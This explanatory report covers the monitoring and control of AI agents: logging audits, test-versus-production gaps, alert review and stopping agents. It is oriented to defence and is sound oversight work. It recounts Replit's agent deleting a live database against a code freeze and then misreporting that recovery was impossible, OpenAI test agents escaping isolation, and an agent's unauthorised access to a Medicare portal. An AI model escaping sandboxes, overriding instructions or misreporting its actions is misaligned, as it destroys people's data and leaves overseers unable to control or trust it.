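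Federal audits rest on firmer evidence, and they show that logging is poor. *Cybersecurity* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), assessed 23 civilian agencies against logging rules from the Office of Management and Budget. The agencies had until August 2023 to reach tier 3, the highest. Three did, three more were at tier 1, and the remaining 17 were at tier 0, or "not effective". The agencies had made more progress in installing detection software on their computers and other devices, and 16 reported coverage of at least 80%. Agencies told GAO that staff shortages and technical difficulties with logging were among the obstacles to preparing for incidents.

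An agency could have many logs and still be at Tier 0, because under OMB's *M-21-31*, the 2021 memorandum that set the rules, one failing component could keep the whole agency there. GAO recommended that 19 agencies fully implement the logging requirements, and as of May 2026 all 19 recommendations were still open. The agencies had not given GAO enough evidence to close them, but some may have improved without meeting the full standard.

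OMB replaced the rules that month. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) sets new minimums for the share of a system's hardware and software that appears in the agency's inventory and for the share of that inventory with usable logs. Multiplying the two minimums gives the minimum share of all assets with usable logs, assuming nobody collects logs from assets missing from the inventory.

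| Level | Assets in the inventory | Inventoried assets with usable logs | All assets with usable logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| 3 | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 4 | 95% | 95% | about 90% |

An agency could therefore meet both 80% targets with usable logs from fewer than two-thirds of its assets. *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026) says CISA published its guidance on 20 August 2026. The deadlines run from that date, so agencies have until 18 December to reach level 1 and until July 2027 to reach level 3.

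The new percentages count assets, not the actions that a control guarantee depends on. If the insurer had 100 machines and programs and collected logs from all but the mainframe, it would score 99% for collection and still have no record of actions on the ledger. Vought partly guards against this by telling agencies to prioritise their most valuable systems. The overall level also depends on an agency's weakest element, so excellent storage can't make up for poor collection.

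### Cost, privacy and retention

The 2021 rules required agencies to keep logs in active storage for 12 months and in cheaper cold storage for another 18, according to GuidePoint Security's *OMB M-26-14*. Vought concludes that keeping so much data without a clear use was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) adds that agencies needed new tools to make sense of the data. The new baseline is to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a full year.

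One agent's records can be fairly cheap to store. If each of the invoice agent's 12,000 daily actions adds 20 kilobytes to the transcript, a year of working days comes to about 60 gigabytes. But if the harness saves the whole conversation at every step, at 200 kilobytes a time, the total is 600 gigabytes, most of it repetition. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents' logs are often large and repetitive, which also makes them harder to search. The insurer can store each document once and refer to it by number in later steps.

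Privacy is a better reason to limit what the insurer keeps. A transcript may include a customer's address or a description of an injury from a claim file. Pirch and colleagues point out that sensitive data can appear in intermediate messages that users were never meant to see. Copying all of this into a central store would let many more people read it and would let a thief find it in one place.

Deleting the account numbers, though, would prevent the monitor from detecting a changed bank account. The insurer could instead replace each number in the central store with a code that is always the same for the same account. Reviewers could then see that the account had changed without seeing the number. The full transcript could stay in a separate store that staff can open only for an investigation, with a record of who opened it.

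How long to keep records depends on how long it takes to discover harm. A garage may complain about a missing payment within a month, but an overpayment might go unnoticed until the annual audit. The mainframe keeps its records for 30 days, which would be too short for many investigations. The insurer could keep the ledger's full log in cheap storage for at least a year, and only the most recent six months in the more expensive searchable store.

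### Which records to fix first

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion* lists log sources roughly in order of priority, starting with the security software that detects threats on individual computers. That order makes sense for a company looking for intruders. For the invoice agent, the insurer should start with payments and changes to suppliers' bank details, because those actions could do the most harm and are the hardest to reverse.

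The ledger already logs both, so the quickest improvement is to copy its log every 15 minutes instead of once a night. The insurer could also hold any payment entered after half past five for the next day's file, so that every ledger entry in today's file reaches the monitor before six. Next, the connector should record what it actually entered alongside the agent's request number, and keep that record through restarts.

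The insurer should start collecting the log for file transfers to the bank. It can shut down the contractor's file transfer instead of monitoring it, because the contractor's project ended years ago.

Getting the mainframe to log lookups would probably be the most expensive change, because someone would have to alter old software that staff are reluctant to touch. Removing the agent's permission to read customers' files costs much less, and the insurer would then no longer need a log to find out whether the agent had opened them.

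## Comparing the test environment with the systems in use

Better logs would show what the invoice agent does in the real ledger. But the monitor's 80% catch rate comes from tests on a copy of the cloud application and a simple stand-in for the ledger. That rate applies to the real systems only for actions that work the same way there and look the same to the monitor.

Suppose the insurer lists 20 kinds of harmful act that the agent's real access would allow, and the testers can reproduce 12 of them. The monitor's 80% catch rate applies to those 12. If each kind is equally likely, the catch rate across all 20 would be 48% if the monitor missed the other eight and 88% if it caught them all. The testers could narrow that range by building a better copy of the ledger, but not by repeating the same 12 acts more often. If the better copy let them reproduce 18 of the 20 and the monitor still caught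 80% of those, the range would be 72% to 82%.

An agent that recognises a test may also behave differently, and a ledger with a handful of suppliers and no payment history doesn't look much like a working one.

### What test copies leave out

Companies mostly build test copies so that programmers can check whether a change to an application works. These checks require the application but not everything around it. Copying real data creates a second place someone could steal it from, so test copies often hold invented records.

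Test environments often omit shared services. The insurer has one email system and one login service, so a test copy must either do without them or connect to the real ones. Leaving them out makes the test less realistic, but connecting to them gives agents a way out of the sandbox, and a test payment notice could reach a real garage. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that in July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI left an environment the company had intended to isolate. The incident shows that a sandbox's isolation depends on the services attached to it.

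Test copies start with a few new accounts, while the real systems have accounts from decades of projects, some with permissions that nobody remembers granting. An agent that is given one of these accounts can do things in production that it could not have attempted in the test.

The internal network is usually more open too. The agent's machine might be able to contact three others in the test, but in an office where the firewall guards only the outer edge, it may be able to contact nearly every machine on the network. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that poor segmentation, meaning weak barriers between parts of a network, lets an intruder who compromises one agent's environment move into others. The same weak barriers would let the agent itself reach machines that have nothing to do with invoices.

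Overnight batch jobs, which process a day's entries together, rarely run in a test environment, so an action can look harmless there because its consequences never occur. If the agent changes a garage's status code in the real ledger, nothing happens until a job reads the code at night and drops the garage from the next payment file.

Undocumented dependencies are harder to copy because nobody has a list of them. The Audit Office of South Australia's *Review of legacy ICT systems* (2026) describes a child protection department whose case management system dates from 2009. The department told auditors that staff rely on manual workarounds, duplicate data entry and supplementary systems to do their core work. A faithful copy of the case management system would include none of these, so an agent could pass every test on the copy and still overwrite a field in the live system that staff use for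 another purpose.

Some systems have no test copy, because a second mainframe is expensive or the manufacturer no longer sells the hardware. Engineers then write a simulator that returns the replies they expect. These replies tend to be closer to what the manual describes than to what the real machine returns.

### How common legacy systems are

Government audits give the most reliable figures on how many old systems organisations still use, but they don't record how many of them have test copies.

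The *State of digital government review* (2025), by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, estimates that legacy technology made up 28% of systems in central government departments in 2024, up from 26% in 2023. In police forces and NHS trusts, the share ranged from 10% to 60–70%. The review drew on a survey of more than 500 leaders at 120 public organisations and on data that organisations supplied. It found no comprehensive record of legacy IT, even for central government, so the 28% is not based on a full count.

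No newer estimate had replaced the 28% by February 2026, when the minister Ian Murray answered a question in Parliament. But Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*, gave it as a share of "public sector systems", which covers far more than the central government departments in the review.

The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) reports that UK government departments had at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024, and that the government did not know how vulnerable they were to attack. By January 2025, 28 organisations had identified 319, according to Civil Service World's *Departments have underestimated threat posed by cyberattacks, MPs warn*. They rated about a quarter of these red, meaning that problems were likely and would be serious. Departments assess themselves and some may have looked harder, so the increase doesn't prove that more systems had become obsolete.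 DSIT sent MPs new data in February 2026 but asked them to keep it confidential for security reasons, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

In the United States, GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) says the extent of legacy IT in the federal government is unknown. GAO asked 24 agencies to name the three systems they most needed to modernise and got 69 names. It scored each system on 16 attributes, such as age and vendor support, and selected the 11 with the highest scores, which were about 23 to 60 years old. Because the agencies nominated their worst systems, the results can't show what share of all federal systems is old. GAO does give shares for one agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), from work it published in 2023.

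The South Australian auditors' review is more useful here because the auditors asked agencies for full lists. They judged applications against the state's cyber security criteria and operating systems against vendors' end-of-support dates.

| Organisation | Items counted | Legacy share |
|---|---|---|
| South Australian agencies | 812 applications | 24% |
| South Australian agencies | 1,026 databases | 16% |
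| South Australian agencies | 3,181 operating systems | 24% |
| South Australian agencies | 11,602 hardware devices | 49% |
| IRS | Applications | 33% |
| IRS | Software instances | 23% |
| IRS | Hardware assets | 8% |

The South Australian figures may be too low because some agencies had incomplete inventories. They also exclude the health department's applications, which were too numerous to report.

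In South Australia, hardware was about twice as likely as applications to be out of date, while at the IRS the pattern was reversed. One of the US Treasury's tax systems is 59 years old, but its oldest hardware is one year old, so an inventory that recorded only the age of hardware would make the system look modern. The applications matter more for a control guarantee because an agent's actions take effect there.

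Definitions of "legacy" vary as well. The UK government's definition includes products that suppliers no longer support and technology that has become too expensive to be worth keeping, according to TWinFM, a news service for facilities managers. The US Department of Defense calls a system legacy if it is due to be retired within three years, which excludes old systems that nobody plans to replace. GAO found that the department had a 60-year-old contract system with no modernisation plan.

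An agent that uses several applications has a more than 24% chance of encountering a legacy one. If it uses five chosen at random from the South Australian list, the chance that at least one is legacy is about 75%. The applications in a business process aren't a random selection. Of the 195 legacy applications, 148 were key business applications, and at three of the nine agencies every key application was legacy.

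### The Replit database deletion

Failing to separate test from production can cause harm on new technology too. Replit runs an online platform where people build applications by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, had been building an application on Replit for nine days when the agent deleted the application's live production database. SaaStr lists the losses as 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

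Replit applications at the time used a single database for both development and live data, although SaaStr had assumed there were two. The agent was therefore working on live records whenever it tried something out, and no technical barrier prevented its experiments from affecting the business.

Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes during a "code freeze" and had repeated the warning eleven times in capital letters, but the platform had no way to enforce the freeze. Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, its explanation was that it had panicked at empty query results. A model can generate a plausible explanation after the event whether or not it is true, so the lack of enforcement is better established than the panic.

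A monitor would also have struggled. Developers routinely delete test tables, but the same command is disastrous on live records. Because one database held both, a monitor that read only the command could not have distinguished the two cases. A catch rate measured on dummy records would not have applied to live ones.

The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it. Fortune describes the recovery as manual, while The Stack quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying that the platform had backups and a one-click restore. According to SaaStr, the agent gave the wrong answer because it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Lemkin told Fortune that the mistake was relying on the agent's answer without challenging it. If an organisation's staff practise restoring data before an agent starts work, they need not rely on the agent to tell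 them whether it can be done.

Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that Replit would separate the two databases automatically. The separation began in beta, and Replit planned to extend it to all users within weeks, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Replit also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the documentation and worked on a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed most of this but noted that the planning mode still wouldn't enforce a code freeze.

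According to Replit's current documentation, *Development and production databases*, the agent can read the production database through a copy but cannot change it directly. If the agent removes a column from the development database, however, the change reaches production when the user publishes the application. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user to approve them.

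Publishing also doesn't copy grants, which are permissions, or triggers, which are rules that a database runs automatically when data changes. Suppose a developer writes a trigger that blocks payments above a limit. The trigger would pass a test in the development database, but the published application wouldn't have it unless somebody added it there separately.

After announcing separate databases, Replit kept the old shared ones running until 8 June 2026, nearly 11 months after the deletion. Under the old system, a person who copied an application also got a connection to the original's database. Replit's documentation still explains how to check whether an application uses one database for both development and live use. In a forum thread, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user found separate databases annoying during rapid development and asked for the old arrangement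 back. Another suggested connecting the live application to the development database. A separation that exists during a test may therefore be gone a month later because someone found it inconvenient.

### A record of every difference

The insurer can look for such surprises before it relies on the test result, first by listing every connection out of the sandbox. An engineer can start with the sandbox's settings, then use network records to see which machines the agent and its tools actually contacted over a full month, since some connections occur only at month-end. The engineer then needs to follow each connection from machine to machine until it ends or leaves the company, which would reveal the forgotten transfer to the contractor.

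The engineer should then do the same for the test environment. A connection that exists only in production is a way out of the system that the test didn't cover, and a connection from the test environment to a live service is a danger during the test. To check for a shared database, the engineer can add a harmless, clearly marked record to the test copy and search for it in production. This check would have revealed the shared database at SaaStr.

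The engineer next compares permissions by listing what the agent's account can do in each environment, including permissions it gets from groups, and finding the differences. Suppose the test account could carry out four kinds of transaction, and the insurer hasn't yet replaced the shared mainframe account used in production, which can carry out 31. The test then provides no evidence about the other 27. Removing permissions the agent doesn't need usually takes less work than testing them.

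The insurer can record the differences in a table like this one.

| Difference | In the test | In production | Part of the result it undermines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier records | Clean | Duplicates and shortened names | The false alarm rate, and the catch rate for payments to the wrong supplier |
| Ledger account | Enters payments only | Also changes bank details and reads customers' files | The catch rate, which covers no act that needs the extra permissions |
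| File transfer | Absent | Sends a folder to the bank and a contractor | The claim that the sandbox has only three exits |
| Overnight jobs | Never run | Act on the day's entries | The catch rate for acts that do harm later |
| Ledger speed | Instant | Slow at month-end | The false alarm rate, because the agent repeats requests |
| Other agents | None | The clerks' agent edits invoices first | The catch rate when a document is wrong before the approved agent reads it |

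For each row, the insurer can add the missing feature to the test, remove it from production, or stop applying the 80% to that part of the work. The contractor's file transfer is easy to remove. The duplicate suppliers belong in the test, because cleaning up the real records could take years. If nobody can reproduce the overnight jobs, the insurer can claim 80% only for the acts tested and has no figure for harm that happens overnight.

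If a system has no test copy, engineers need a better stand-in. They could record a month of the ledger's real replies, disguise the personal details and have the stand-in return them with the original errors and delays. It still won't reproduce situations that didn't come up that month. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends phased deployment, in which an agent starts with little access, gets more as continuing evaluations support it, and loses access after failures. The insurer could begin with small invoices from ten garages to see how the agent copes with the real ledger, though a month without incidents would be poor evidence about rare harmful acts.

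The agencies also advise varying the test conditions, such as the timing, the tools available and whether other agents are present. The insurer could plant the same harmful acts mid-month and at month-end, with and without the clerks' tidying agent. If the catch rate is 85% in one setting and 60% in another, reporting only the average would hide the 60%, which is the more useful number.

Any of these results can become outdated, so the insurer should retest when the developer updates the model, when an engineer changes the connector or the monitor's threshold, and when the agent's account gains a permission. A short retest is better than none but can easily miss a decline. Suppose staff plant 20 harmful acts and investigate only if the monitor flags fewer than 14. If the true catch rate has dropped from 80% to 60%, the monitor has about a 25% chance of flagging 14 or more, and the decline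 would be missed. With 100 acts and a cut-off of 70, that chance is under 3%. The 20-act test might be enough after a change to one permission, but the insurer should use the 100-act test for a new model.

### Whether old systems hold agents back

A system's age can also protect it. Many old systems have no interface through which modern software could send them instructions, so an agent can't alter their records. Slow systems also limit how much an agent can do in an hour. At the insurer, payments wait until the file leaves at six, which gives staff time to intervene.

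The audits offer some support for this view. One US agency told GAO that it can no longer update components of one system, so it protects that system by isolating it from the agency's network and the internet. An agent on an office computer would have no route to it. In South Australia, other applications often prevented agencies from upgrading old systems, so the agencies used network segregation to limit which machines could reach them. Segregation is weaker protection than full isolation. If other applications depend on an old system, they probably exchange data with it, and an agent that can use one of those applications may have an indirect route to the system.

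The insurer built a connector to let the agent into the mainframe, so the mainframe is no longer protected by being hard to reach. Since then, its lack of a modern interface has mostly hindered the defenders, who can't properly trace or log the agent's actions there. GAO found similar weaknesses. Eight of the 11 systems it reviewed would need modernisation to support zero trust, which checks every request, even one from inside the network. An old system that relied on being hard to reach may have few other defences once an agent gets in.

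The lack of a connector does not protect a system from agents that operate a screen. Such an agent reads the display and uses the keyboard and mouse as a person would, so it can work with any system that a clerk can. Organisations have plenty of work that might tempt them to use one. DSIT reports that people can apply online for Pension Credit, a UK benefit, but case workers then have to re-enter the information in several separate legacy systems. An agent that took over this typing would be using systems whose designers assumed that a human would read each screen.

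Slowness would help less than it seems to, because an agent left running from 6 p.m. to 8 a.m. could still make 1,680 entries, at 30 seconds each, before anyone arrived.

The insurer can count isolation as a protection once it has checked it. An engineer should try to reach each old system from the agent's machine and from ordinary staff computers, where an unapproved agent would run. If a clerk's computer can open a mainframe session, an agent on that computer can too, so the mainframe isn't isolated from agents. The engineer should repeat the check when the company modernises its systems. A new ledger could bring separate accounts and better logs, but it would probably also have an interface that any program with a valid token could use, and the old comparison with the test environment would no longer apply.

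## Reviewing alerts and stopping an agent in time

Even if the insurer's tests match its real systems and the monitor flags 80% of harmful actions, a flagged payment goes to the bank at six unless somebody reads the alert, believes it and stops the payment. Harmful actions are rare, so nearly every alert that person reads will be a false alarm.

### More alerts than reviewers can read

Suppose a larger organisation's agents perform 200,000 actions a day, about 17 times as many as the insurer's. Two of those actions are harmful, and the reviewers have time to check 200 alerts a day. The organisation can choose between a monitor that catches more harmful actions and one that raises fewer false alarms.

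| | Catches 80%, flags 1% of harmless actions | Catches 60%, flags 0.1% of harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms a day | About 2,000 | About 200 |
| Harmful actions flagged a day | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Share of alerts that reviewers can read | 10% | 99% |
| Harmful actions that are both flagged and read | 8% | Nearly 60% |

Over 250 working days, the agents attempt 500 harmful actions. Reviewers would read alerts about 40 of them with the first monitor and about 300 with the second, although the first would look better in a laboratory test.

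The 8% figure assumes that reviewers pick alerts at random. If they start with the oldest, they do much worse, because 1,800 new alerts join the backlog every day. After ten working days they would only just have finished the first day's alerts.

Reviewing the alerts with the highest suspicion scores first works far better. Reading the top 200 alerts has the same effect as raising the monitor's threshold until it produces only 200. If the first monitor still catches 60% at that threshold, the organisation gets that rate without buying anything. It should quote 60% in its control guarantee, since nobody reads the alerts that would add the other 20 percentage points.

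The organisation could recover those points, raising its catch rate from 60% to 80%, by hiring about 19 more reviewers. At five minutes an alert, two people can read 200 alerts a day, but 2,000 would take about 21 people.

Some companies will prefer to have an AI agent sort the alerts first. SecurityInfoWatch reports that 29.2% of the organisations in EMA's survey already used agents in security operations. Suppose a sorting agent closes 90% of the first monitor's false alarms but also closes 20% of the real alerts. Reviewers could then read almost everything that remained and would see about 64% of harmful actions, only slightly better than raising the threshold. Agents may also create hidden work. In Splunk's survey, 14% of respondents said AI agents had made problems harder to detect and resolve, and Palmer notes that a main reason was the time spent double-checking what the agents said.

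Human reviewers also close real alerts by mistake. With the second monitor, they read about 170 alerts for each real one, so "false alarm" is the right answer more than 99% of the time and becomes easy to give without looking. If they wrongly close one real alert in ten, the 60% falls to 54%. A manager can measure this error rate by adding a few planted alerts to the queue each week and counting how many the reviewers recognise.

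### Why old systems set off false alarms

A monitor judges an action partly by how unusual it looks, and old systems make ordinary work look unusual. The insurer's ledger causes the agent to repeat requests and hesitate between near-identical suppliers. It also returns an error code that newer software can't interpret, so the agent opens several other records to find out whether a payment went through, which can look like snooping to a monitor.

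Staff workarounds can also make legitimate work look suspicious. Years ago, clerks at the insurer began typing "HOLD" into a garage's address field to mark a disputed bill, because the ledger had no field for disputes. An agent that follows this custom appears to be corrupting an address. Other legitimate jobs, such as changing the tax code on every supplier's record, happen only once a year, so a month-long test would not have included them.

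The monitor often can't look up the facts that would clear the agent. For example, it might flag a payment to a garage's new bank account because it can't access the letter announcing the change, which is a scanned image in another department's archive. The reviewer often can't look up these facts either and may need a colleague with access to the mainframe.

Either effect can sharply reduce the share of harmful actions that reviewers see. If the second monitor's false alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, it produces about 600 alerts a day. Reviewers can read only a third of them, so the share drops from nearly 60% to 20%. If the false alarm rate stays at 0.1% but each alert takes 15 minutes to review instead of five, the share also drops to 20%.

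False alarms from old systems tend to come in bursts, too. Suppose a team receives 100 alerts on each of 18 ordinary working days and 1,100 on each of two month-end days. The average is 200 a day, exactly what the team can read. But if the team doesn't go back to unread alerts, it misses 900 on each month-end day, for a total of 45% of the month's alerts. The month-end days may also have the most payments.

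The insurer can add exceptions to the monitor for known quirks, but the monitor will no longer check whatever those exceptions cover. Ignoring a repeated request for the same payment within ten minutes is fairly safe if the ledger gave no reply, but ignoring all repeated requests would also hide duplicate payments. After adding an exception, the testers should plant the harmful acts most similar to it and see whether the monitor still flags them.

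### Minutes or hours

EMA asked its 202 respondents how they would deal with an agent's out-of-scope action. Mascellino reports most of the answers, and SecurityInfoWatch adds the share who would discover the action at a scheduled review.

| Response to an out-of-scope action | Share |
|---|---|
| Detect and contain it within minutes, by automated means | 32.2% |
| Need hours and manual steps | 54.5% |
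| Identify it at a scheduled review | 8% |
| Usually learn of it first from a customer or partner | 3.5% |

These are the respondents' own accounts of their organisations, not timings of real incidents. With a sample this size, the 32.2% could be anywhere from about 26% to 39%. In the last two groups, about 11% of the sample, either nothing raises an alert or nobody investigates the alert soon enough to matter.

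A response time of hours may be adequate for a misfiled document, but it is long for an agent that makes payments. *Agents Without Guardrails* (Dasher, 2026), a blog post for the survey's sponsor, points out that an agent can take hundreds or thousands of actions while a security team investigates an alert. Dasher is Cequence's marketing chief, but the arithmetic is sound. If the insurer's agent works ten hours a day, it takes 1,200 actions and makes 120 payments an hour. A three-hour investigation would allow another 360 payments, most of them probably correct.

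Automatic containment is faster, but it also acts on false alarms. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the insurer's agent would trigger about 12 false alerts a day. If each one shut the agent down, somebody would soon turn off the automatic shutdown.

The insurer can avoid this by making the automatic response small. An alert could hold one payment while a clerk phones the garage, and the agent could carry on with the others. Twelve ten-minute calls a day would take two hours. Stopping the agent entirely would need stronger evidence, such as a clerk confirming that a held payment was wrong. This works only for actions that the software can hold, so the agent still needs limits on actions that take effect immediately.

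### Who may give the order

In the insurer's case, the duty manager wanted approval from a director who was on a train. Unclear responsibility is common. According to Palmer, 42% of Splunk's respondents said their main difficulty in observing AI was that a different team was responsible for it. At the insurer, the engineers run the agent, the security team receives its alerts, accounts payable understands its payments, and a mainframe administrator controls the account, so none of them can stop it completely without the others.

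The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* advises organisations to name an executive who is accountable for the risks from their own use of AI. It also tells boards to accept in advance that internet-facing services may be briefly unavailable while staff fix vulnerabilities. That advice concerns urgent repairs, but it would also help if boards accepted in advance the downtime caused by stopping an agent. For example, it would be much easier for a duty manager to stop a payments agent if the board had already accepted an hour without automated payments.

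A sensible rule lets anyone on duty stop the agent but only the accountable executive restart it. An unnecessary stop delays 120 payments an hour, which staff can usually send the next day. Waiting for permission to stop the agent could let a wrong payment go out that can't be recovered. The rule works less well if stopping the agent also halts claims payments to customers, which is another reason to give the agent's connector a separate mainframe account.

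Staff also need to know that a mistaken stop won't count against them. If the first clerk to stop the agent has to spend a week explaining the decision, the next one will ask a director before acting, which delays the stop.

### Access that survives a shutdown

Stopping a program and ending its access are separate jobs. If an engineer shuts down one copy of the invoice agent, a sub-agent that holds its access token can keep using the token. Companies also commonly run software that restarts failed programs, so a new copy may be running within seconds. If the engineer instead cancels the token but leaves the program running, the agent can keep working through any other login it has.

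A token can still work after someone cancels it. Many tokens carry a digital signature and an expiry time, and an application can check both without contacting the login service. This is fast, and it lets the application keep working when the login service is down. But these checks don't show whether a token has been cancelled, so the application will accept a cancelled token until it expires.

The insurer's cloud application contacts the login service for each request, so a cancelled token stops working there within a minute. If the application checked only the token's signature, a one-hour token cancelled at a random moment would work for another 30 minutes on average, long enough for about 600 actions. Short expiry times limit this problem, but they don't help with static credentials such as API keys and fixed passwords, which the Cloud Security Alliance found organisations widely relied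 on for their agents.

Login services often also issue a refresh token, a longer-lasting key that a program exchanges for new access tokens. If staff cancel only the access token, the agent can use the refresh token to get another.

For the insurer, a complete stop involves six places.

| Place | What staff have to do | What continues if they forget |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's software | Stop every copy and turn off automatic restarts | New copies of the agent |
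| Login service | Cancel access and refresh tokens, including those of sub-agents | Requests to other applications |
| Connector | Stop it and clear its queue | Payments the agent has already requested |
| Mainframe | Disable the account and close any open session | Entries through the open session |
| Outside suppliers | Replace the agent's API keys | Whatever those keys open |
| File transfer | Hold the payment file | Payments that are already in the ledger |

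Staff should start with the action that has the nearest deadline. Before six o'clock, they should first hold the file, then close the mainframe account, and then deal with the agent. Engineers will naturally start with the agent instead, because it caused the trouble and is easiest to reach. They also need to save the agent's transcript before deleting anything, or investigators may be unable to work out what the agent did.

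An agent is easier to stop when a system checks its authority at every action, because one change to a central rule blocks its next request to every application that uses the rule. Only 34.2% of EMA's respondents said their organisations did this. Most relied on periodic reviews or on permissions they had granted earlier, which staff have to find and remove one system at a time.

### Pilots that ended and logins that didn't

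Companies also stop agents for ordinary reasons, and often leave the agents' access in place. Respondents to EMA's survey had indefinitely paused or formally discontinued about 30% of agent pilots (SecurityBrief UK gives 31%). Mascellino reports that companies never cleaned up many of these pilots, which had credentials and access to production systems. Security concerns were a major factor in 48.5% of the stalls, so some of the remaining logins may belong to agents that raised those concerns.

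EMA wrote "many" without giving a number, but its finding agrees with the Token Security survey, in which the Cloud Security Alliance concluded that weak decommissioning was creating long-term risk.

Logins can stay open after a pilot ends because pilots rarely have a closing date. The budget runs out, the team moves to another project and the engineer who set up the connections leaves. Pausing a pilot can be worse than cancelling it, because nobody wants to remove access that the team may need again. If a company has ended six pilots with three logins each, it has 18 logins to close, and some of them will be on old systems where closing an account requires a separate form.

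Leftover access weakens a control guarantee in two ways. Someone can steal a leftover login and use it, as the Drift thief used the chatbot's tokens. A server restart may also start a paused agent again after the team has disconnected the agent's monitor to save money.

The insurer can set every new pilot account to expire after perhaps 90 days unless a named owner renews it. Access then ends even if everyone forgets about the pilot. For systems that don't support expiry dates, the account administrator needs a reminder and the authority to close the account if nobody replies. The administrator should also check whether any old account has logged in since its pilot ended.

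### What staff can undo

Containment prevents further harm. It doesn't repair what the agent has already done, and some actions are much easier to reverse than others.

| What the agent did | Remedy | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a note in the cloud application | Restore the earlier version | As long as the application keeps old versions |
| Changed a garage's bank details | Re-enter the old details from the mainframe's log | 30 days, unless the insurer keeps a copy of the log |
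| Entered a payment in the ledger | Cancel the entry | Six o'clock that evening |
| Sent a payment to the bank | Ask the bank to recover the money | Depends on the banks and the recipient |
| Emailed a customer's file to the wrong garage | None, except to ask the garage to delete it | Already past |

Restoring a backup is a poor way to fix a few wrong entries. If the insurer returns the ledger to its state three hours earlier, it loses the records of about 360 payments to remove perhaps two wrong ones. If the file has already gone to the bank, the restored ledger will also lack payments that the bank has made. Staff usually need to reverse the wrong entries individually, which requires records complete enough to identify them.

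Few companies seem to have practised recovering from an agent's harmful actions. Rubrik, which sells backup and recovery software, says in a release reported by AAP that only 30% of organisations have robust, tested ways to roll back such actions. It also says that 73% have defined the minimum set of systems they need to stay in business, but fewer than half of those test it regularly. At most 36% of the whole sample therefore have a minimum set that they test regularly.

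### The Medicare portal incident

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal belonged to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending and was running it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

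The incident is useful for studying response times because the government later gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the sequence of events, with times in Australian Eastern Standard Time. Some other accounts date the access to 18 June, probably because it was still 18 June in the United States.

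| Date | What happened | Days after the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an address for security tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox | 84 |
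| 14 September | They start checking whether the reported weakness is real | 87 |
| 15 September | They confirm it | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and senior cyber security officials have learned of the incident | 92 |

Services Australia also reported the matter to the Australian Cyber Security Centre on 15 September, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). It first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on Guardian reporting. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public two days later.

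OpenAI failed to detect what its own agent had done for up to 54 days, and found out only through a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It then waited at least another 29 days before telling Services Australia. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and provide a detailed account, but admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

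OpenAI also chose a slow route for its notification, writing to a public mailbox instead of contacting the Australian government directly. Albanese called this "unacceptable", according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said it should have handled its response better.

The agency's delay began when the email arrived and went unread for almost 36 hours. If the sweep takes place at a fixed time each day, no message should go unread for more than 24 hours, so staff may have skipped Thursday's sweep or overlooked the email. They found it on Friday afternoon and began checking its claim on Monday. Services Australia's security operations centre works around the clock, but its analysts didn't take up the case until Monday night.

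The news then took until 19 September to reach the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute, nine days after the email and four days after staff had confirmed the weakness. The email described a "security vulnerability" and reported no loss of personal information, so the staff who read it could reasonably have taken it for a routine report. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet later reviewed the response. In its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, it judged that the government's procedures were well designed and tested for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise a novel incident of this kind. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications early.

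OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days between the access and the briefing of senior officials. Services Australia also could have noticed the access during those 83 days, but did not. Coker quotes Ax Sharma of the security company Manifold Security, who considers the incident's most important lesson to be how long both organisations took to detect it.

Some of Services Australia's weaknesses had been visible earlier. The national auditor, ANAO, found that the agency missed the legal 30-day limit for assessing possible data breaches in 2022–23 and 2023–24, although it met the limit in 2024–25. The audit covered privacy procedures, so it can't explain why one email was read late, but it also found that the agency was too slow to resolve earlier findings about user access.

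The delays probably did little damage, because the portal held statistics and the agent appears to have kept no lasting access. Similar delays would do much more damage to the insurer, which could be in either organisation's position. If its agent harmed a garage's systems, the insurer would have to notice and tell the garage. Or a garage might discover a wrong payment and write to whichever address it could find.

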